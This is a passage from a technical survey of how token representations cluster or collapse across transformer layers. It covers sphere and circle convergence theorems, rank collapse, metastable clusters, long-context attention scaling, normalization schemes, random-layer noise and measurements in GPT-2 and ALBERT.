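$$\varepsilon^2(1-t)(d-2-t).$$

For $d\ge3$ this is positive for every pair that does not coincide. The energy is an increasing, convex function of the similarities, so it rises on average, which means at least one direction raises it. On a circle, $d=2$ and the change is $-\varepsilon^2t(1-t)$, so pairs less than 90 degrees apart move apart on average and the argument fails.

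Convergence on the circle took longer to prove. Geshkovski and colleagues first proved it for $\beta$ below a constant times $1/n$ and above a constant times $n^2$. For large $\beta$, they show that in a stable arrangement, every group of coinciding or nearby tokens must have another token within a distance $\tau$ of roughly $1/\sqrt\beta$, because otherwise moving the group would raise the energy. The tokens therefore form a chain. If $n\tau<\pi$, the chain fits into half the circle, where all pulls on the outermost token point inward, so the arrangement cannot be at rest unless all tokens coincide. With 1,000 tokens, this condition requires $\beta$ to exceed about 100,000.

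Criscitiello and colleagues extended the range of small values to $\beta\le1$. They also constructed an increasing, convex attraction on the circle under which five or more tokens have a positive probability of getting stuck apart, so those two properties alone don't guarantee convergence. *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao, 2025) then proved that attention converges from almost every start for every $\beta\ge-0.16$. This range includes the positive values that earlier work left open and slightly negative values, where attention favors dissimilar tokens. The proof adds up a stability condition over all the gaps between neighboring tokens instead of following a chain, so $n$ cancels from the two sides of the inequality. Below $-2/3$, convergence from almost every start fails for large numbers of tokens.

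### How fast the tokens merge

Convergence as $t\to\infty$ is useful for understanding a 60-layer network only if the tokens also merge quickly. Geshkovski and colleagues prove an exponential rate when all tokens start within an open hemisphere and $V=I$, for any $Q$ and $K$. Let $w$ be the pole of the hemisphere. The token farthest from $w$ attends only to tokens at least as close to $w$ as itself, and softmax gives each of them a positive weight. It therefore moves closer to $w$ or stays put, so no token can leave the hemisphere.

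Random tokens always start in a common hemisphere if there are at most as many tokens as dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, such as 1,536 tokens in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the probability is exactly one half. For much longer texts, it is close to zero.

The rate in the proof is $1/(2ne^{2\beta})$ or better, which for 1,000 tokens and $\beta=1$ guarantees a reduction by a factor of $e$ only every 15,000 units of depth time. This is far too pessimistic. If all tokens start at right angles to one another, symmetry keeps all pairwise similarities equal, and the whole system reduces to one equation for their common value $\rho$:

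$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

With 1,000 tokens and $\beta=1$, the similarity reaches 0.5 after about 3.5 units of time and 0.99 after 5.8. With a million tokens, it reaches those values after 6.9 and 9.2 units. The time grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens $n$, because the pull strengthens as soon as the tokens begin to share a direction.

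Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this equation should also describe tokens that start at random positions. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that it does with probability at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$, for sufficiently large $d$. Even for two tokens, this bound is positive only if $d$ exceeds $6\times10^{57}$. Their simulations are better evidence, because with 32 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, the tokens merge close to when the equation predicts.

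If each layer were one unit of time, a 40-layer network with these weights would merge its tokens long before the last layer. Real networks evidently differ from this model in step size, weights, or both.

### Without normalization

Tokens can also run off to infinity if nothing keeps them on a sphere. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, study this case by dividing out the growth. For $V=I$, tokens typically grow like $e^t$, and the rescaled tokens $z_i=e^{-t}x_i$ obey

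$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^n w_{ij}(z_j-z_i),\qquad w_{ij}\propto \exp\!\big(e^{2t}\langle Qz_i,Kz_j\rangle\big).$$

Growth has the same effect as making attention increasingly sharp. The factor $e^{2t}$ is already about 400 at $t=3$, and each token soon attends almost entirely to the tokens that score highest with it.

If $Q^\top K$ is positive definite, meaning that $\langle Qx,Kx\rangle>0$ for every nonzero $x$, each rescaled token $z_i$ converges either to zero or to the boundary of a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. In simulations from random starts, the tokens go to the corners, and there are usually far fewer corners than tokens. Two opposing effects produce this shape. Each $z_i$ moves toward a weighted average of the others, so the smallest convex region containing the tokens can only shrink. But a token inside that region is pulled toward tokens farther out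 until it reaches the limiting boundary.

When tokens are points on a line, the leaders are the leftmost and rightmost tokens. For $V>0$ and $QK>0$, Geshkovski and colleagues prove that every token except at most one eventually attends to only one of these two. The attention matrix then consists almost entirely of zeros and ones, and for almost all starting positions of the tokens its rank is 1 or 2, however long the text.

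Another of their theorems assumes that the eigenvalue of $V$ with the largest absolute value is real, positive and simple (it has only one independent eigenvector $u$), and that $\langle Qu,Ku\rangle>0$. $V$ need not resemble the identity. Each token's component along $u$ grows fastest, so it comes to dominate the attention scores, and the tokens with the largest components become the leaders. After rescaling by $e^{-tV}$, every token approaches one of at most three parallel hyperplanes. Some of the value matrices in ALBERT meet the condition on $V$, as do about 14% of random $128\times128$ matrices.

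This clustering is much weaker than convergence to a single point. Tokens in 768 dimensions that lie on the same hyperplane agree in one coordinate but may differ in the other 767. Rescaling also hides the distances between tokens. If two rescaled tokens approach each other like $e^{-t/2}$ when $V=I$, the original tokens move apart like $e^{t/2}$. The original tokens still end up pointing in the same direction, which is what later layers use if they normalize their input.

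One strength of these results is that they do not depend on small steps. With $V=I$, a layer of step size $h$ replaces $z_i$ by

$$\frac{z_i+h\sum_j w_{ij}z_j}{1+h},$$

which is still a weighted average of the tokens for any positive $h$, including the step of 1 in a real transformer. The shrinking region therefore survives the change from a differential equation to layers, whereas a condition for decay to zero can fail when the steps are too large.

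The theorems of the two papers, together with the later results on the sphere and the circle, require the following:

| Normalized? | Dimension and $\beta$ | Matrices | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | $d\ge3$, any $\beta\ge0$ | all identity | one cluster from almost every start |
| yes | $d=2$, $\beta\ge-0.16$ | all identity | one cluster from almost every start |
| yes | $d\ge2$, $\beta\to0$ | $V=I$, any $Q$ and $K$ | probability of one cluster approaches 1 |
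| yes | $d\ge n$, any $\beta>0$, random start | $V=I$, any $Q$ and $K$ | one cluster, exponentially fast |
| no | any $d$ | $V=I$, $Q^\top K$ positive definite | zero or the boundary of a polytope, after rescaling |
| no | any $d$ | leading eigenvalue of $V$ positive and simple, $\langle Qu,Ku\rangle>0$ | at most three parallel hyperplanes, after rescaling |
| no | any $d$ | $V$ equal to $\lambda I$ on one subspace, with smaller eigenvalues on the rest; $Q^\top K$ positive definite | polytope in the first subspace, no constraint in the rest, after rescaling |
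| no | any $d$ | $V=-I$, $Q^\top K=I$ | all tokens at the origin |

(The rows without normalization absorb $\beta$ into $Q$ and $K$.)

### Very long texts and the mean-field limit

Token order does not matter in these models, so one can describe a text by the distribution of its tokens over the sphere. As the number of tokens grows, this distribution may approach a smooth density $\mu$ that obeys the continuity equation introduced for attention without normalization. In this mean-field limit, each token responds to the average effect of all the others, and its own influence on any other token vanishes.

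In the standard estimate, the distance between the $n$ tokens and the density grows by at most a factor $e^{Ct}$ over depth time $t$, for some constant $C$. Castin and colleagues proved this kind of stability, including for weights that change with depth. But the estimate guarantees little in high dimensions, because the initial distance for random tokens shrinks only like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. With $d=768$, halving that distance takes $2^{767}$ times as many tokens.

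Taking the number of tokens to infinity can also change the outcome. A uniform density on the sphere is a fixed point, because all pulls cancel. A finite sample of tokens is never perfectly uniform, and the small imbalance grows until the tokens gather. Rigollet reports a theorem that if a density's average vector is not zero and $|\beta|$ is below a threshold that depends on the starting density, the density contracts to one point, and its distance from that point falls at least as fast as $e^{-t/100}$. Some bound on $\beta$ is necessary, since at large $\beta$ certain densities converge to several clusters instead. Finitely many tokens on the same sphere merge into one cluster from almost every starting arrangement, so a prediction for very long text at great depth can depend on whether length or depth grows faster.

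### A version of attention with a natural energy

The energy argument for softmax attention needed a specially weighted distance. The usual distance between densities is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass has to travel to turn one into the other. In *Sinkformers*, Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) proved that softmax attention is not a gradient flow for this distance, because its interactions are not symmetric. Each token divides its weights by its own total, so the weight token $i$ gives to $j$ generally differs from the weight $j$ gives to $i$.

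Their remedy is to normalize the columns of the attention matrix as well as the rows. Sinkhorn's algorithm alternates between the two until all rows and columns sum to one, which makes the matrix "doubly stochastic". Softmax is its first step. If $Q^\top K$ is symmetric and $V=-Q^\top K$, the resulting attention follows the steepest descent of an energy. In the limit of very sharp attention, and after subtracting a term that moves each token by itself, the density of tokens obeys the heat equation

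$$\partial_t\rho=\Delta\rho.$$

With a repulsive sign, tokens then spread out like heat. Rigollet notes that with an attractive sign, softmax attention on the sphere formally leads to the heat equation run backward, in which every small concentration of tokens grows.

Sander and colleagues found some support for this version. In three transformers, for images, translation and 3D shapes, the column sums of the attention matrices moved closer to one during training. Replacing softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm in a classifier of 3D shapes raised its mean accuracy over four runs from 85.8% to 88.3%. But the approach does not work for text generators. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, which brings the first column's sum to one. The second token therefore cannot attend to the first and must also attend only to itself, and the same holds for every later token. The only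 doubly stochastic matrix with a causal mask is thus the identity, which passes no information between tokens.

For ordinary softmax, Castin and colleagues give a modified distance between densities under which the model without normalization is again a gradient flow. They also prove that the corresponding energy is not convex along the shortest paths for this distance, so the usual argument from convexity to convergence does not apply.

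### Rank collapse and the role of skip connections

In all these models, a layer adds its update to the existing token. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, asked what happens without this addition, known as the skip connection. Each attention layer then replaces the tokens by weighted averages, multiplied by a learned matrix. Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix and let $r$ measure how far this matrix is from having identical rows. Dong and colleagues prove that one layer changes $r$ to at most

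$$c\,r^3,\qquad c=\frac{4bH}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query vectors and $b$ bounds the size of the weights. With $c=0.5$ and $r=1$, the bound falls to 0.5, 0.06, 0.0001 and $10^{-12}$ in four layers. The matrix approaches rank 1, and the phenomenon goes by the name of rank collapse.

Averaging with fixed weights would reduce $r$ by a constant factor per layer. The third power arises because the attention weights depend on the tokens. When tokens differ only slightly, they all attend in nearly the same way, and their weights differ by an amount of order $r^2$. These weight differences multiply token differences of order $r$, so their product is of order $r^3$. The bound is useful only for tokens that are already fairly similar. Starting from $r=2$ with the same $c$, the bound grows to 4 and then to 32. In experiments, Dong and colleagues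 saw collapse far beyond the range that the bound covers. BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, all collapsed within a few layers without skip connections.

Skip connections let information bypass attention. The output of a network with $L$ layers becomes a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head or none in every layer, and the path that skips every head delivers the original tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues conclude that there are infinitely many choices of weights for which tokens never become more alike. Their example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention does nothing. This shows only that collapse is avoidable. The model in the sphere theorem includes skip connections, and its tokens still converge to one cluster when $V=I$. Skip connections do slow the collapse, from a third power per layer to ordinary exponential decay, and they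 make the choice of $V$ matter more. For example, $V=-I$ pushes tokens apart when there is a skip connection, but without one it only flips the sign of the average, and similar tokens still collapse.

Feed-forward blocks work against the collapse by magnifying differences between tokens. If a block can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of up to $\lambda$, the constant $c$ becomes $\lambda c$. With $\lambda=4$ in the example above, the bound no longer shrinks. But a looser upper bound does not prove that tokens stay apart. Feed-forward blocks also apply the same function at every position. Once all tokens coincide, their attention averages and feed-forward outputs are identical too, so no later layer can separate them, whatever its weights.

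## What slows or prevents the collapse into one cluster

The convergence theorems describe tokens in the limit of infinite depth. A 100-layer network covers only 100 units of depth time if each layer is a step of size 1, and only one unit if each update is scaled by $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Whether its tokens merge depends on whether they can do so within that time.

In the two-token formula with $\beta=10$, two tokens at right angles initially approach each other at only 0.00009 radians per unit of time, so after 100 units they are about half a degree closer. They take about 1,130 units to get within 10 degrees of each other, compared with 18 at $\beta=5$. This slow phase is a metastable state that would last much longer than 100 layers.

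### Clusters that last exponentially long

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that whole groups of tokens can stay apart in this way. They use the sphere model with identity matrices and assume that every token starts in one of several small caps. A cap consists of all points whose inner product with its center is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest inner product between points in two different caps, after enlarging each cap from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. The theorem requires

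$$1-\alpha-8\varepsilon>\frac1\beta\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon},$$

so the caps must be small compared with the gaps between them, and attention must be sharp. Every token then stays in its enlarged cap until a time $T_2$. From an earlier time $T_1$ onward, the tokens within each cap are exponentially close together. The two times satisfy

$$T_1\le 2n\,e^{8\varepsilon\beta}+en\lambda\frac{\beta^2}{\beta-1},\qquad T_2\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta},$$

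where $\lambda$ sets how close together the tokens must be.

The bound on $T_2$ follows from the softmax weights. A token's score with itself is $\beta$, and its score with a token in another cap is at most $\alpha\beta$, so it gives that other token a weight of at most $e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$. All outside tokens together therefore contribute at most $ne^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$ to its velocity, and at that speed it takes at least $T_2$ to move a distance of order $\varepsilon$.

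In a simulation with five random tokens on a circle and $\beta=4$, two groups formed by about $t=9$ and lasted until about $t=356$. The proven bounds are much looser. For 32 tokens in caps with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and centers at right angles, the theorem applies only above $\beta\approx23$. At $\beta=25$ it guarantees that the groups last at least 1,300 units, but its upper limit on the time they take to tighten is more than 470 units, so it does not show that a 100-layer network would form tight clusters. Large numbers of uniformly random tokens on a circle also rarely meet the theorem's starting condition, although long-lived clusters appear in simulations of that case too.

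Clusters merge one pair at a time. Rigollet reports a theorem for the limit of very sharp attention, in which the closest pair of clusters moves together while the others stand still. The merger time scales as $e^{\beta(1-c)}$, where $c$ is the similarity of the pair. At $\beta=10$, clusters 60 degrees apart therefore merge about 150 times faster than clusters 90 degrees apart. The interaction energy rises in steps, staying nearly flat for a long time before each merger. Rigollet also estimates that the first long-lived state has about $\sqrt\beta$ clusters, up to logarithmic factors, but the calculation for randomly placed tokens covers only one dimension.

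### Long contexts undo the protection

Sharp attention keeps tokens apart because each token attends mostly to itself. In a long text, however, the many small weights on other tokens can add up to more than the token's weight on itself.

The equiangular model, in which all pairs of tokens have the same similarity $\rho$, makes this easy to calculate. Its equation for $\rho$ already gave the merging times at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=10$, two tokens at right angles take about 1,100 units to reach a similarity of 0.5. A thousand mutually perpendicular tokens take about 50 units, and a million take about 7. (A million perpendicular tokens would need a million dimensions, so the last figure is only indicative.)

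Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, ask how fast $\beta$ must grow with the number of tokens to prevent this. They set $\beta=\gamma\log n$. Before normalization, a token then gives itself a weight of $n^\gamma$ and all the others together about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two are equal at $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$, which is a sharp threshold for large $n$. After one attention layer without a skip connection, the similarity of any two tokens approaches

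$$\rho'=\begin{cases}1 & \gamma<\frac{1}{1-\rho}\\[2pt] \frac{4\rho}{1+3\rho} & \gamma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}\\[2pt] \rho & \gamma>\frac{1}{1-\rho}.\end{cases}$$

For $\rho=0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma=2$, or $\beta\approx14$ for a thousand tokens and $\beta\approx28$ for a million. Below the threshold, a single layer makes all tokens identical. Above it, every token attends only to itself, which prevents collapse but also stops tokens from exchanging information. At the threshold, the similarity rises to 0.8.

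A skip connection weakens the collapse. When $\gamma$ is below the threshold, similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 instead of 1 if the incoming tokens have length 1, and only to 0.55 if they have length 10. Chen and colleagues also consider tokens that are not all equally similar. If their similarities range from $\rho_1$ to $\rho_2$, attention pulls the least similar tokens together when $\gamma<1/(1-\rho_1)$ and does nothing when $\gamma>1/(1-\rho_2)$.

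Several long-context methods, including those used in the Qwen models and SWAN-GPT, already multiply attention scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$. YaRN, another long-context method, uses $(\log n)^2$. Chen and colleagues see their result as support for all of these methods, but $(\log n)^2$ eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\log n$, so in their model attention would do nothing in sufficiently long texts under YaRN's scaling.

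The logarithmic law depends on how the tokens are arranged. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study one query and $n$ random keys spread over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Softmax gives comparable weight only to keys within about $1/\sqrt\beta$ of the closest possible match, and about $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ keys lie that close. Attention can therefore select a handful of keys only if $\beta$ grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. With $d=11$, $\beta$ must quadruple when the number of tokens rises from a thousand to a million, whereas under the logarithmic law it must only double. If the scores are independent and Gaussian, the critical $\beta$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is a factor of 1.4 over the same range. The power law matters mainly if keys occupy a low-dimensional surface, because random keys in hundreds of dimensions almost never come close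 to a query in texts of realistic length.

### Normalization sets the speed

Because of the normalization before the logits, only the direction $\theta_i$ of a token's vector affects the output, not its length $r_i$. In Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, the directions obey the same equation under six different normalization schemes, except for a factor $s_i$ that slows them down:

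$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{s_i}\big(a_i-\langle\theta_i,a_i\rangle\theta_i\big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention average of the directions. Normalization after each block (Post-LN) keeps every vector at length 1, so $s_i=1$. Normalization before each block (Pre-LN), as in GPT and Llama models, gives $s_i=r_i$, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Under Pre-LN, the length $r_i$ grows at the rate $\langle\theta_i,a_i\rangle$, which approaches 1 as the tokens align, so eventually $r_i\approx t$.

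In the equiangular model, the remaining gap $g=1-\rho$ then follows $dg/dt=-2g$ for Post-LN, so it decays like $e^{-2t}$. For Pre-LN it follows $dg/dt\approx-2g/t$ and decays like $1/t^2$. Between $t=10$ and $t=20$, the gap shrinks by a factor of nearly 500 million under Post-LN and about 4 under Pre-LN.

Karagodin and colleagues favor a third scheme, Peri-LN, which also normalizes the output of the attention block. An average of many perpendicular vectors is short (length 0.13 for 1,000 tokens and $\beta=5$), so early layers under the other two schemes barely move the tokens. Peri-LN rescales the average to length 1, which raises the initial growth of similarity from 0.0017 to 0.013 per unit of time. The late slowdown is still $1/t^2$.

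None of these schemes prevents collapse. With identity matrices, the directions still converge to one cluster with probability 1 under Post-LN, and the same holds under Pre-LN and Peri-LN when the number of tokens $n$ is less than $e^\beta$. For longer texts under those two schemes, the theorem does not rule out that some token's vector stops growing steadily in length instead.

### Positional encoding

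Absolute positional encoding adds a vector to each token before the first layer. This changes where tokens start but not the equation they follow, and Pham and colleagues find that it has little effect on the tokens' long-run behavior. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on their positions, so the score of two tokens also depends on how far apart they are in the text. In a plane with $Q=K=I$, a relative rotation of more than 90 degrees makes the score of two identical vectors negative. The condition for convergence to zero requires such scores to be positive, which may help explain why rotary encoding counteracts that convergence.

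Tokens that diverge to infinity can still cluster by direction. In simulations by Pham and colleagues, they form a few groups whose members move in the same direction, so these results do not show that rotary encoding keeps directions apart.

### Random layers

The effect of noise depends on whether all tokens receive the same noise. Independent noise on each token would keep the tokens spread out if it were strong enough, as Rigollet notes for the Kuramoto model. But random weights act as the same noise on all tokens.

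Shared noise can bring tokens together without any attraction. Suppose each layer multiplies the gap between two tokens by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies the gap by 0.75, so the gap shrinks in the long run. Engel and Shalova (2026), in *Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere*, prove that random linear layers make tokens cluster in this way even without attention. A linear layer moves $-x$ in the opposite direction to $x$, so opposite tokens stay opposite, and the tokens gather at two opposite points rather than one.

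Random biases break this symmetry because they push both groups in the same direction. *Random Quadratic Form with random forcing* (Shalova, 2026) shows that with small biases, the tokens first gather at two opposite points at a rate of about $1/2$. The two groups then merge at a rate of about $\gamma^2(d-1)/2$, where $\gamma$ is now the size of the biases relative to the weights. In 768 dimensions, the time scale for merging is about 26 units for $\gamma=0.01$ and 2,600 for $\gamma=0.001$. A network with very small biases would therefore stop at two clusters.

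Agazzi and colleagues prove that the noise from random feed-forward blocks can remove the attention model's long-lived states and drive all tokens to one point exponentially fast, even if attention is weakly repulsive. For feed-forward blocks with ReLU activation and no biases, noise alone brings nearby tokens together at a rate of $1/(2d)$ in $d$ dimensions. In 4 dimensions the rate is $1/8$, and tokens visibly cluster in a simulation of 20 units of depth time. In 768 dimensions it is $1/1536$, which is far too slow to matter within 100 units. Random biases increase the rate.

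Randomness in the value matrices can prevent tokens from collapsing into one cluster. At $\beta=0$, all tokens have the same attention average and receive the same random push, which brings them together. At large $\beta$, each token attends mostly to itself, so the value matrix acts much like a random linear layer, and opposite tokens can stay opposite. Fedorov and colleagues prove that two tokens must end up either together or opposite each other, and that $\beta$ and the dimension determine whether the second outcome has positive probability. Opposite groups also appear in their simulations with more tokens. Rank collapse still occurs in these cases because all tokens lie on one line through the origin.

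### Value matrices other than the identity

Clustering results for the sphere mostly assume $V=I$. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (Li, Maranzatto and colleagues, 2026) allows general matrices, but it restricts tokens to a circle and uses linear attention, where the weight is the score $\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle$ itself instead of its exponential. If $x_j$ changes sign, both its weight and its value change sign, so its effect on other tokens stays the same. Full clustering in this model therefore means two opposite clusters.

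For the same reason, the tokens affect one another only through the average of $e^{2i\theta_j}$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle of token $j$. This complex number has length 1 exactly when all tokens lie on two opposite points. In general, its evolution also depends on other features of the token distribution. But for infinitely many tokens whose doubled angles start in a particular bell-shaped distribution (a wrapped Cauchy distribution), it obeys a closed equation that Li and colleagues can analyze. The outcomes for almost every start in this family are:

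| $Q^\top K$ | $V$ | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| trace positive or determinant at most zero | $I$ | two fixed clusters |
| negative definite symmetric part | $I$ | no full clustering |
| $I$ | symmetric, largest eigenvalue at least zero | two fixed clusters |
| $I$ | symmetric, all eigenvalues negative | no full clustering |
| $I$ | $\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\-b&a\end{pmatrix}$ with $a>0$, $b\ne0$ | two clusters that rotate forever |
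| $I$ | $\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\-b&-a\end{pmatrix}$ with $0<a<b$ | endless oscillation without clustering |
| $I$ | the same matrix with $a\ge b>0$ | two fixed clusters |

The eigenvalues of $V$ explain the last three rows. In the rotating case they are $a\pm ib$, where the real part gathers the tokens and the imaginary part turns them. For the last matrix they are $\pm\sqrt{a^2-b^2}$, which are imaginary for $a<b$ and real for $a>b$. When they are imaginary, each starting state follows its own closed orbit, and a certain quantity stays constant along it. Nearby orbits do not converge, so none is a limit cycle.

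Li and colleagues prove that clustering with fixed endpoints still occurs after small changes to the special starting distribution, under slightly stronger conditions on the matrices. The proof does not cover finitely many tokens, but they found similar behavior in simulations with more dimensions and with softmax attention.

They also suggest that small changes to the weights, such as rounding them to save memory, could alter a model's output if its matrices lie near $a=b$. This is doubtful at realistic depth, because the closer the matrices are to that threshold, the more layers it takes for the two outcomes to look different. With $b=1$, an orbit close to the clustered state takes about 7 units of time at $a=0.9$, 22 at $a=0.99$ and 70 at $a=0.999$.

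### What a designer could infer

Longer texts require sharper attention even outside the idealized model. If all of a head's scores lie within a range of 10, no token can receive more than $e^{10}$ times the weight of another, so in a text of a million tokens the largest possible weight is about 2%. For one token to receive half the weight in a text of $n$ tokens, the range of scores must be at least about $\log n$, whatever the matrices are. How far beyond this minimum a designer should go depends on the geometry of the queries and keys, which the theories assume rather than predict.

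The effect of vector length is also general, because an update of a given size turns a longer residual stream vector less, whatever the update contains. Growth in the residual stream therefore slows useful changes as well as collapse. Karagodin and colleagues cite findings that engineers can remove deep layers from large language models with little loss of performance, so slower contraction does not by itself show that a model uses its depth better. Their preference for Peri-LN is less general because it assumes identity matrices and no feed-forward blocks.

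The results on noise apply to networks before training and could help in choosing initial weights and biases. Fedorov and colleagues found that an image classifier was more accurate when its value matrices started random instead of constant, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering.

The number and lifetimes of clusters, and the exact threshold $1/(1-\rho)$, depend on the idealized model. Before using them to choose $\beta$, a designer would need to know how similar a trained model's tokens are, how far each layer moves them and what its value matrices do.

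## What trained models do from layer to layer

Whether trained weights gather tokens as the theorems describe is something one can measure, by running a text through a model and comparing its token vectors at every layer. Farid did this with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. His measure is the length of the tokens' average direction,

$$\rho_l=\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{x_i^l}{\|x_i^l\|}\right\|.$$

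$\rho$ equals 1 if all tokens point the same way and is close to 0 if their directions cancel. In a long text, its square is roughly the average cosine similarity between two tokens, so $\rho=0.8$ means an average similarity of about 0.64.

In a GPT-2 with random weights, $\rho$ rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, averaged over 20 prompts. In the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

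The random model ends up where the theory predicts, but perhaps for a different reason. Its value matrices are nothing like the identity. Before training, though, attention is close to uniform, so each layer adds a similar vector to many tokens. This makes the tokens' directions more alike, whatever the added vector is. For example, if two unit vectors are at right angles, adding to each the same third unit vector, perpendicular to both, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5.

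The trained model departs from the theory starting at the first layer, because its embeddings are already aligned. Farid suggests, but has not tested, that the parts missing from the idealized model (learned matrices, feed-forward blocks and finite depth) may oppose synchronization, as differing natural frequencies do in the Kuramoto model.

The alignment may also have a simpler explanation, which is that all the tokens' vectors share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared component of length 4 and an individual component of length 3 at right angles to it. Then $\rho$ is about 0.8 even if the individual components are unrelated. The shared component could come from a few coordinates. Farid cites work by Sun and colleagues (2024) on activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and almost independent of the input. Repeating the measurement after subtracting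 the average vector would show how much of the alignment comes from a shared component.

### Looking for clusters

An average direction cannot show whether tokens form separate groups. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, reports a search for such groups in BERT, ALBERT and four sizes of GPT-2. The texts included a Wikipedia article, part of the *Iliad*, French prose and Python code. One measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9:

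| Model | Layers | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | reaches 0.87–0.97 | not tested |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.01–0.16 | about 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0.01–0.16 | not tested |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | about 0 | 1.0 by layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, run for longer | up to 48 | about 1.0 | 1.0 by layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, run for longer | 48 | below 0.30 | not tested |

ALBERT matches the theory most closely because its layers share weights, which lets it run for any number of steps. ALBERT-base was built to run for 12 steps, and at that depth its tokens have barely clustered. By about 24 steps they have all merged, so a trained model can reach the one-cluster state, but in this case only beyond its normal depth.

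A follow-up post from the same project, *Transformers resist their own architecture*, concludes that the architecture pushes tokens together and that training produces weights that keep them apart. The results for ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large support this. The smallest GPT-2 fits less well, since Farid found about the same alignment in the last layers of the trained and untrained versions. At peak alignment, around nine in ten token pairs in the trained version have a cosine similarity above 0.9, yet the model still predicts different words at different positions. So high cosine similarity is poor evidence that a model has lost the distinctions between its tokens.

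To find the groups, the project used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters points in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. It found around 50 clusters in every trained model, together containing about half of the tokens. The project also followed clusters from one layer to the next. In ALBERT-base, a Wikipedia paragraph produced about 287 clusters over 48 steps. They lasted 5 steps on average and 27 at most, and there were about 57 mergers.

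The theory of metastability predicts clusters that last for a while and then merge, but finding them is weak evidence for the theory. The project counted any two close tokens as a cluster, and a random cloud of points also contains such pairs. If each layer changes the vectors only a little, close tokens will also stay close for several layers without any special mechanism. The theory's stronger claim is that clusters last much longer than they take to form. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* tried to measure the ratio of these two times but does not rely on the result, because the method also counted the fully merged state as a long-lived set of clusters.

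The project then tested whether tokens attend mainly within their clusters. It treated attention as a network of links between tokens and computed a connectivity score, which is near 0 if the tokens split into groups that barely attend to one another. Some heads in trained ALBERT scored low, while every head in untrained ALBERT mixed all tokens and scored around 0.97, so the difference must come from training. In GPT-2 all heads scored near 0, but so did those of an untrained GPT-2 Large. The GPT-2 result is an artifact of the causal mask, because computing the score involves first making the attention matrix doubly stochastic, which under a causal mask pushes it toward the identity.

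### Where the theory fails

With identity matrices, the interaction energy cannot fall. In the trained models, it fell by more than 0.1% in at least one layer for every model, text and value of $\beta$ tested, so some tokens must have moved apart. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* suggests that the value matrices may be responsible, because their negative or complex eigenvalues can repel or rotate tokens. However, the project compared states before and after whole layers, so the feed-forward blocks could equally be the cause.

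The untrained controls don't show whether training causes these drops. In untrained ALBERT, the energy rose steadily at low $\beta$. For untrained GPT-2 Large, the first post reports drops on most texts, but *Transformers resist their own architecture* reports a steady rise.

The first post also claims to have falsified the prediction that tokens merge faster in higher dimensions, because ALBERT-base, with 768 dimensions, collapsed before ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048. This comparison cannot test the theorem, which holds the weights at the identity while the dimension changes, because the two models have different weights. The post proposes that the largest absolute eigenvalue of the value matrix $V$ determines how fast tokens merge. That is plausible, because larger updates turn tokens further, but the evidence comes from only a few models and leaves out the output matrix that attention applies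 after $V$.

### Small steps in the middle

The middle layers of trained models come fairly close to behaving like a differential equation, in that no single one matters much. Farid cites Lad and colleagues (2024), who found that deleting or swapping middle layers does much less damage than changing the first or last ones.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) for the finding that a linear map predicts each layer's representations almost perfectly from the previous layer's. This is partly expected, because the skip connection copies each layer's input into its output. For example, if a layer adds a vector that is at right angles to its input and one tenth as long, predicting no change accounts for 99% of the output's squared length.

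Farid reports that Sarfati and colleagues (2024) found that token trajectories also stay close to a low-dimensional surface, using little of the available space. This describes where trajectories usually go, which is not enough to establish an attractor. Establishing one requires disturbing a trajectory to see whether it returns, or computing the Jacobian.

### How layers stretch small differences

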